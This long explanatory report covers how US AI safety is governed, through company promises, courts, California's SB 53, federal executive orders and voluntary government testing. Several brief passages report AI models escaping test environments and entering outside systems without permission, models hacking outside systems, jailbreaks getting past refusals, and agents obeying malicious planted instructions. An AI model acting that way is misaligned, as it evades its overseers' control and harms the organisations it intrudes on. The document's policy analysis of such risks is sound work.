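# How the United States leaves AI safety to companies, courts and states

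## Who is responsible for AI safety in the United States

In the United States, the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have the first responsibility for its safety. Congress has never passed a law requiring developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before they train or release it. The country relies instead on public promises by the companies, lawsuits after something has gone wrong, laws in a few states, and presidential orders to federal agencies. These differ in who is in charge, when they act, and how they can deal with a company that doesn't want to comply.

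General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write software, answer specialist scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. No federal agency is responsible for approving them the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

### Frontier developers and catastrophic harm

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) defines the term to cover anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training. Computing power is a rough proxy for what a model can do. The law's heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators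 chose these thresholds to spare smaller companies, but acknowledged in the law that those companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk too.

AI products can do many kinds of harm, including bad medical advice and libel, but the argument over frontier developers is mostly about catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price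 does not count as property damage. The numbers are a political choice, and an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Small-scale versions of the second and third kinds of incident have already happened. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents do not show how likely a catastrophe is, but the companies do not dismiss the possibility. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating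 ambition*.

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. An old dam with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any given year has about a 96 percent chance of standing throughout an engineer's forty-year career, so she would learn very little from its survival about the danger to the town downstream. Similarly, an AI developer's clean record is very little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

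Lawyers distinguish ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs, from ex post remedies, which follow it. A learner must pass a driving test before driving alone, and a driver who knocks down a cyclist pays the hospital bill. The United States uses both for cars. For frontier AI it relies mainly on ex post remedies, with some ex ante duties under state law and a number of ex ante promises that nobody can enforce directly.

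### Company promises

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. Leading developers made the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) to the Biden administration in July 2023. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the current set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 accord), on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI in general. The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements.

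The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, keep an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest. In December the companies accepted dates for some of these steps, including 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

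A promise leaves action to the company, and its main advantage is that the company can act early, before it releases a model. If the company changes its mind, it may lose customers, staff or the President's goodwill, but it breaks no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

A voluntary promise can still acquire some legal weight. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that advertises one safety practice and follows another may have misled people, which can be unlawful even if the practice was optional.

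### Courts

Courts act when somebody sues, usually after an injury. The claim is normally in tort, a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation or a change of conduct. A shopper who slips on a wet supermarket floor and sues over her broken wrist brings a tort claim.

A shopper who slips on a puddle in a store would sue for negligence, which means harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Her case is strong if staff left the puddle there all morning, but weak if another customer dropped a bottle ten seconds before she fell. Under strict liability, the care taken makes no difference. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a visitor, even if the cage was solid. Public nuisance concerns a right that the public holds in common. If a quarry keeps dumping rubble on a public road, the state can ask a court to stop it without waiting for each driver to sue over a burst tyre.

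Courts can hear such claims without an AI law. Tort law applies to software companies as it does to supermarkets, and SB 53 expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. The injured person has to prove the case, including that the developer's conduct caused the harm. If she wins and the developer ignores the judgment, court officers can seize its assets. A developer that defies an order to change its conduct risks punishment for contempt.

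Courts usually act only after harm has occurred. A judge can sometimes forbid a harm in advance, but only if someone comes to court and shows that it is close. A company also cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, so the threat of damages deters it less when a court might award more than that. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

### State law

State legislatures can impose binding duties before any harm occurs. California has done so with SB 53, which has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Because developers hold most of the technical knowledge, California lets them design their own safeguards and gives public bodies some power to check their claims.

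In California, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. No state official approves the framework or the model in advance. If the company fails to publish, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, conceals a serious incident or breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test, and much less for the largest developers.

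Federal law can also preempt, or override, state laws. Sometimes Congress sets a minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage, and sometimes it bars states from regulating at all, as with airline fares. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. So far Congress has left state AI laws in place. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) recounts that Congress considered overriding them twice in 2025 and declined both times, once after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state rules from a larger bill.

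### The President

An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to federal officials. Executive orders have become the main tool of federal AI policy because they are quick to issue and need no vote in Congress, but their legal reach is limited.

No statute gives the President a general power to make law by order. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated to him. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither the Constitution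 nor any act of Congress authorised it.

Courts now use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in that case. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action. Where Congress has been silent, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, as Truman did. Congress had considered government seizure to settle labour disputes in 1947 and had rejected it.

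A presidential order requiring every frontier developer to obtain a licence before releasing a model would probably fail in court, because Congress has enacted no general licensing scheme for AI and the Constitution does not give the President alone the power to license private companies at home. A narrower order might survive if it rested on an existing statute. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the President give priority to contracts that matter for national defence and allocate materials to them, and Trump relied on it in April 2020 to keep meat-processing plants running. A future president could try to impose particular duties on AI developers under a statute like this, and courts would then have to decide whether the statute authorises them.

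Trump has not tried to license developers. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of 2 June, invites developers to give the government early access to certain models, but they can legally decline. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law has to yield to the Constitution and to federal statutes, and an executive order is neither. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, concludes that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws preempts nothing. The order does instruct the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold.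 The Brennan Center observes that the government has to base any suit against a state on a federal statute or the Constitution, not on the order. The Justice Department has since joined a suit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

Bullock considers money the stronger source of pressure on states. The order puts conditions on part of a $42.45 billion broadband programme, and a poor rural state may drop an AI bill rather than lose its share. This pressure also has limits. When Trump tried in his first term to deny federal grants to "sanctuary" cities, a federal appeals court ruled that the power to attach such conditions belonged to Congress.

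Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's October 2023 order imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Unlike the President, Congress could create a licensing duty, set a national standard or preempt state laws. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the November 2026 midterm elections made some such law more likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all of them vote.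 The morning after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats would probably hold at most about 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, so they would need many Republican votes.

### What "market-led" means

People often call the American approach to AI safety market-led, meaning that the developer chooses the safeguards. The company decides which dangers to test for, how much risk is too much, and whether a worrying result should delay a release. Customers, investors and insurers may press it to be careful. The law still applies, and a court, an attorney general or a future Congress may find afterwards that the company was not careful enough.

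By this definition, even California's system is largely market-led. According to the State Assembly's analysis, the earlier draft of the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and asked developers to explain their own. Under SB 53, large developers choose their own approach but must publish it and follow it. For medicines, by contrast, a federal agency decides before the first sale whether the manufacturer's evidence is good enough.

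### The four positions and what divides them

Some people want to leave safety mainly to the market, arguing that developers know their systems best and that early rules would lock bad guesses into law. Others would make developers pay for the harm they cause, expecting liability to make them careful. A third group looks to the states, which have already passed laws while Congress has not. A fourth wants a federal regulator that can stop a dangerous model before it does harm. These positions overlap in practice, and a supporter of federal licensing can also want strong tort law.

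Evidence can inform much of the disagreement over who should be responsible for AI safety. Companies have been making safety promises since at least 2023, and we can check whether they kept them. Lawsuits against the makers of tobacco, opioids and social media give some indication of what courts can achieve against a rich industry, and how slowly. The first AI cases are now adding to that evidence. It is also uncertain whether a state government has the staff and expertise to oversee a frontier developer, whether differing state laws help or get in the way, and how far the federal government can override them. The hardest disagreement is over whether remedies after an accident are enough. If the worst AI accident would cost more than any company could pay or any insurer would cover, a remedy may come too late to compensate the victims, and the prospect of it may be too weak to prevent the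 accident.

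## Federal policy by executive order, 2023 to 2026

From early 2024 to January 2025, the federal government required developers of the largest AI models to report on their safety tests. President Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office. Since then, the government has asked, but not required, developers to show new models to its testers before release, and several have agreed.

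### Biden's reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* dealt with fraud, discrimination, jobs and competition as well as national security, and mostly instructed federal agencies. One short section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from private companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, enabling powerful cyberattacks or deceiving the people who were supposed to control them.

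Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they kept intruders out. They had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and how they protected the weights. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous.

Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the main threshold. The order was therefore aimed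 at the next generation of models, and it covered them early by requiring companies to report their plans.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Trump had used for meat-processing plants. The Act lets the government demand information about industries that matter for national defence, and wilful refusal is a crime. Opponents objected that Congress had passed the Act to keep the armed forces supplied, and that requiring companies to keep reporting on commercial software stretched it too far. No court settled the question while the order was in force.

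Even at its strongest, the duty only required companies to report, so a company could send the government an alarming test result and release the model the next day.

### The AI Safety Institute

In November 2023, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes technical standards and has no power to inspect AI companies, so the institute could test a model only if the developer let it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

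The institute and its British counterpart then tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The institute could publish that finding but couldn't order Anthropic to act on it.

### Revocation and Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, three days later. The new order made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The order relied on Trump's authority over federal officials and put no safety duty on developers.

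The reporting duty lapsed, as did a regulation the Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly. The institute survived because the department had created it separately and its testing relied on agreements with companies, which the revocation did not affect.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the government testers after the duty ended. Both had an interest in this, since government specialists can find problems that a company's staff have missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

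### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Such a plan has even less legal force than an executive order. It recommends work to agencies, and each agency still needs legal authority and congressional funding to do it.

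Much of the plan was deregulatory. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, quotes the plan's goal of removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan proposed asking businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back. Agencies were to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funds. The plan also called for a review of investigations opened under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, in case they burdened AI companies.

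The plan was more ambitious on evaluation than its reputation suggests. It proposed that the federal testing centre lead checks of frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and write guidance so that every agency could test the systems it used. It also proposed a centre where operators of power grids and other infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats, and a rule that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

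The plan also acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposed a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and on methods for keeping models under control.

These proposals fit with the deregulation because they gave work to the government and left companies free to ignore the results. The plan gave the government no power to delay the release of a model that did badly in a test.

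Trump used federal purchasing to put some pressure on developers. In July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319. According to McDermott, it allows the government to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Developers that don't sell to the government can ignore it. His December 2025 order targeted state laws and did not address developers' safety practices.

### What the federal testing centre does now

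In June 2025, before the plan came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained the main contact for companies that wanted government testing. Its new instructions were to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, to look for weaknesses in foreign models, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

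Its published work soon followed the new instructions. In September 2025 it reported tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

Voluntary testing has grown under Trump. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in place, although CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The government can test models before release and again afterwards. The Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards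 and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes the tests much more informative, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still know a great deal about them, and a user can get that information with the right jailbreak.

The centre is weaker than its list of partners suggests. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Six months earlier, MeriTalk had quoted a newly appointed director, Chris Fall. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and a White House office has asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at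 U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Evaluators who answer to political staff may hesitate to tell them that a favoured company's model is dangerous. Without published results, outsiders would struggle to tell whether that had happened.

Some related work remains public. In October, Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the centre. It should help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In July, NIST also launched a platform that grades models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

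### The June 2026 order on frontier models

In the spring of 2026 the administration changed direction. Anthropic had withheld from the public a model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software without human help. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that Trump, who had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing 15 months later to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

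The order that followed was milder. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Its binding instructions all go to federal officials. It gave them 30 days to strengthen the government's computer defences and to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, for finding and repairing software flaws. It also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing federal criminal laws.

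The order set up a two-step process for frontier models. First, officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and signals intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Second, officials had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, will get the model early so that they can repair their systems.

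The order offers the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer releases it to its other trusted partners. Several news reports instead described 30 days of access before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave the government two days of access would still be within the terms. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

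Biden's order covered models based on the computing power used to train them, while Trump's covers them based on what they can do. Ability is the better guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. But the tests in Trump's order are secret and concern only cyberattacks, so they would not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking. The order also gives the NSA the deciding role. Officials must consult the Commerce Department, among others, through the director of NIST, but the order does not name the testing centre.

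Trump cited the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general terms, but no particular statute for the early access scheme. He didn't need one, because he was instructing his own officials, and companies take part voluntarily. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, complained that the order still lets companies release their models. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but that disclaimer can be revoked as easily as the rest of the order.

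Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is good reason to classify tests of hacking ability, since a detailed test could serve as instructions. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing what companies have agreed to do, or what happens when a model does badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

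### The national security memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the June order, sets rules for how cabinet secretaries and the heads of the intelligence services and other security offices buy and use AI. They must adopt AI faster and make sure that the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A president can give such instructions because he commands the armed forces and directs the executive branch. The memorandum affects developers only if they sell to these agencies.

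The memorandum rescinded a Biden-era policy on the use of AI in national security operations, according to MyChesCo's *Trump Orders Faster AI Deployment Across U.S. Military, Intelligence Agencies*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text offers only "lip service" to constitutional rights. This dispute over government surveillance and weapons is important, but it has little to do with whether a company tests a commercial model before release.

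### A new name and a task force

Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026, directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one. Earlier regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* treats this as a separate step that could eventually change the law.

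The name change did not create or end any safety duty. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

On the day he signed that order and the 2026 accord, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Five days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leading members as Clayton, who heads it; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Their job is to coordinate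 federal work on AI and to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others.

A president can assemble such a group of officials without asking Congress, but he can't give it powers that its members lack. Ferguson's agency can sue a company that deceives its customers, and Michael's department buys a lot of technology, but nobody on the list can stop a company from releasing a model.

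So far the Force has worked through meetings. It agreed on the December and January deadlines with the six companies that signed the accord, and the White House announced the deadlines on one of its X accounts, as Stan reports.

### Can companies plan around executive orders?

An AI developer commits money to data centres years before it trains the models that will run in them, and executive orders give it little basis for predicting what safety work the government will expect by then. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and Trump's policy moved from removing constraints to seeking early access in about the same time. The White House invited AI executives to a signing of the June order in late May, then abruptly called it off, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The president who takes office in January 2029 will be able to revoke all of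 this policy in a day.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argues that codification turns a posture into a "clear, credible commitment". Such a commitment matters most for spending that pays off slowly. A company might build a secure facility for outside testers, or train staff to work with classified material, if it knew that its competitors would have to do the same for the next ten years. It has less reason to do so under an executive order that may not last that long.

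But the burden on companies has been smaller than this argument implies. They had plenty of warning of the biggest reversal, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump's orders have also required so little that developers have had little to plan around. Companies could decline to join the June scheme, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept their testing agreements through a change of president.

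Instability has done more damage on the government's side. The testing centre has had three names in three years, has lost its permanent leadership and no longer publishes its research. Evaluating models well requires specialists who stay long enough to compare one generation with the next, and a centre whose mission changes with each administration will struggle to keep them.

The gaps in compulsory reporting also matter for rare disasters, which could happen at any time. The reporting duty was in force for about 12 of the 37 months after Biden signed his order, which gives little reassurance. Voluntary testing has partly filled the gap, but it doesn't cover a developer that prefers to keep a bad result to itself.

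The main defence of executive orders is that they are fast. Trump signed the June order four weeks after Axios reported the change of direction, and officials had a framework by August, while Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. Speed is valuable when a new model can break into systems that were safe the month before, and a badly designed early rule is easier to correct if a president can rewrite it. One verdict in CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, by two of the council's experts, is that the order is a good start but "more robust policy is needed".

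Executive orders seem to work well as a first response, when the government needs to organise its own experts and ask companies for help. They are a poor foundation for a lasting duty, and a president can remove a safeguard just as quickly, before anyone has checked whether it was working. A lasting duty can still be flexible. Congress could require safety reports by statute and let an agency adjust the details, as it does with limits on air pollution. This would be slower than an executive order. The Commerce Department proposed its quarterly reporting rule in September 2024 and still hadn't finished it when Biden left office four months later.

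## The case for leaving safety mainly to the market

People who favour the market approach would let developers release models without asking permission. They would rely on competition, reputation and ordinary law to make developers careful. They see a danger in a federal statute on AI safety because it would outlast a change of president even if it were badly designed.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this approach "permissionless innovation". In R Street's *Weekend Interview* he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls a "mother, may I" approach to policy. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* sums up his rule that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. Under this rule, a company could release a chatbot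 without approval, and the state would prosecute anyone who used it to swindle pensioners.

David Sacks, who was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, makes a similar argument. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary, and said that product liability and market pressure already disciplined them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that he also thinks public fear of AI is "becoming a panic".

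Most people in this camp would accept some rules. Sacks told Bloomberg he would accept some transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the interview, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). But he and his allies reject a government office that decides which models may be released.

### Developers know more than regulators

Judging whether a model is safe enough requires knowing what it can do, which safeguards work and how people use it. Developers learn these things daily, while a regulator would learn them late and mostly from the developers.

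*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, points out that developers change their models almost weekly. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, though an AI regulator would probably need AI tools to do its job. Congress may also neglect an agency even when it supports the agency's work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, is short of money and relies on outdated computer systems, although the limits it enforces on AI chip exports have often had the backing of both parties.

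But a company can know about a danger and still have reasons to ignore it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Developers also don't know about every danger. Ball himself writes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed.

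Ball replies that a regulator dependent on companies for information tends to defer to them, so the public bears the burden of regulation without getting an independent judgment. He concedes, though, that the American and British AI safety institutes hired able specialists. The knowledge argument seems to be a strong reason to let developers choose their own methods, as California's SB 53 does, but a weaker reason to let them alone decide whether the results are good enough. Surgeons know more about surgery than hospital inspectors do, but someone other than the surgeons should still track patient deaths.

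### Early rules may fix the wrong safeguards in place

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that regulation tends to create categories and then freeze them. An insurer might use one AI program to reject claims and another to read addresses off scanned forms. A rule that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would put the same burden on both.

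Ball gives the example of several early rules for frontier AI that identified powerful models by the computing power used to train them. Developers then found that extra training after the main run could make a model much better at reasoning, and some thresholds would have missed the resulting models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold can also catch too much, because as computing gets cheaper, the threshold will cover smaller companies that can't afford to comply.

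Legislators can correct such mistakes, however. SB 53 counts later rounds of training towards its threshold. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, since companies change more slowly. Clear rules can also help a new industry. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, recall that registrations of small drones rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set rules for them in 2016.

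The argument for waiting also depends on mistakes being survivable. If an insurer's program rejects valid claims, the insurer can pay them later and the legislature can write a better rule. Waiting makes less sense if the first evidence of harm might be an epidemic.

### What Europe's privacy law cost

The best-known evidence on the cost of early technology rules comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the European Union with those in the United States before and after that date. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals per week fell 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell 39.6 percent.

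In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, halving their number also loses some future successes. Using a model of the app market to account for this loss, the economists estimated that GDPR would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

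These effects are large, but they are weaker evidence about frontier AI than they appear. The investment study covers only the first few months and may overstate the worldwide loss. If an investor backs a start-up in Boston instead of one in Paris, Europe loses a deal and America gains one, so the gap between them grows by two while the total stays the same. The app study relies heavily on a comparison before and after May 2018, so other changes in the store around that time could have affected its results. Neither study measures the value of the privacy that Europeans gained.

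The GDPR also applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a two-person company with a flashlight app, while SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers. Google might easily afford a cost that would close a tiny company.

Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, describe the European evidence as mixed. They find more consistent evidence that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. This counts against vague or constantly changing regulation, but also against leaving the rules to unpredictable future lawsuits.

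### Large companies can capture a regulator

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, which can happen without bribery. An agency that talks to the same few companies every week, and depends on them for technical advice, will gradually see problems as they do. Large companies can also absorb compliance costs that would put a small rival out of business. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, given to Congress, quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful".

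In October 2025, Sacks directly accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, asked whether Sacks had published his own plan for federal regulation (eWeek, *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*).

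The argument resumed in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that the government exempt AI companies from antitrust law so they could discuss slowing down together. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Sacks replied that the companies wanted the exemption so they could "form a cartel". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration took the same view in October.

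Ball thinks capture by the industry is only part of the problem, and notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more about other interest groups. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have reason to fear AI, and a powerful central regulator would give them a single place to lobby. They might, for example, obtain a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI advice that competes with their own.

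A rule isn't bad just because a company has an interest in it. A seat-belt manufacturer would profit from a law requiring seat belts, but the law would still save lives. Legislators can also reduce the harm to small companies by exempting them, as California did. And large companies can gain influence without a regulator. Six of them, and no start-ups, signed the 2026 accord with the President.

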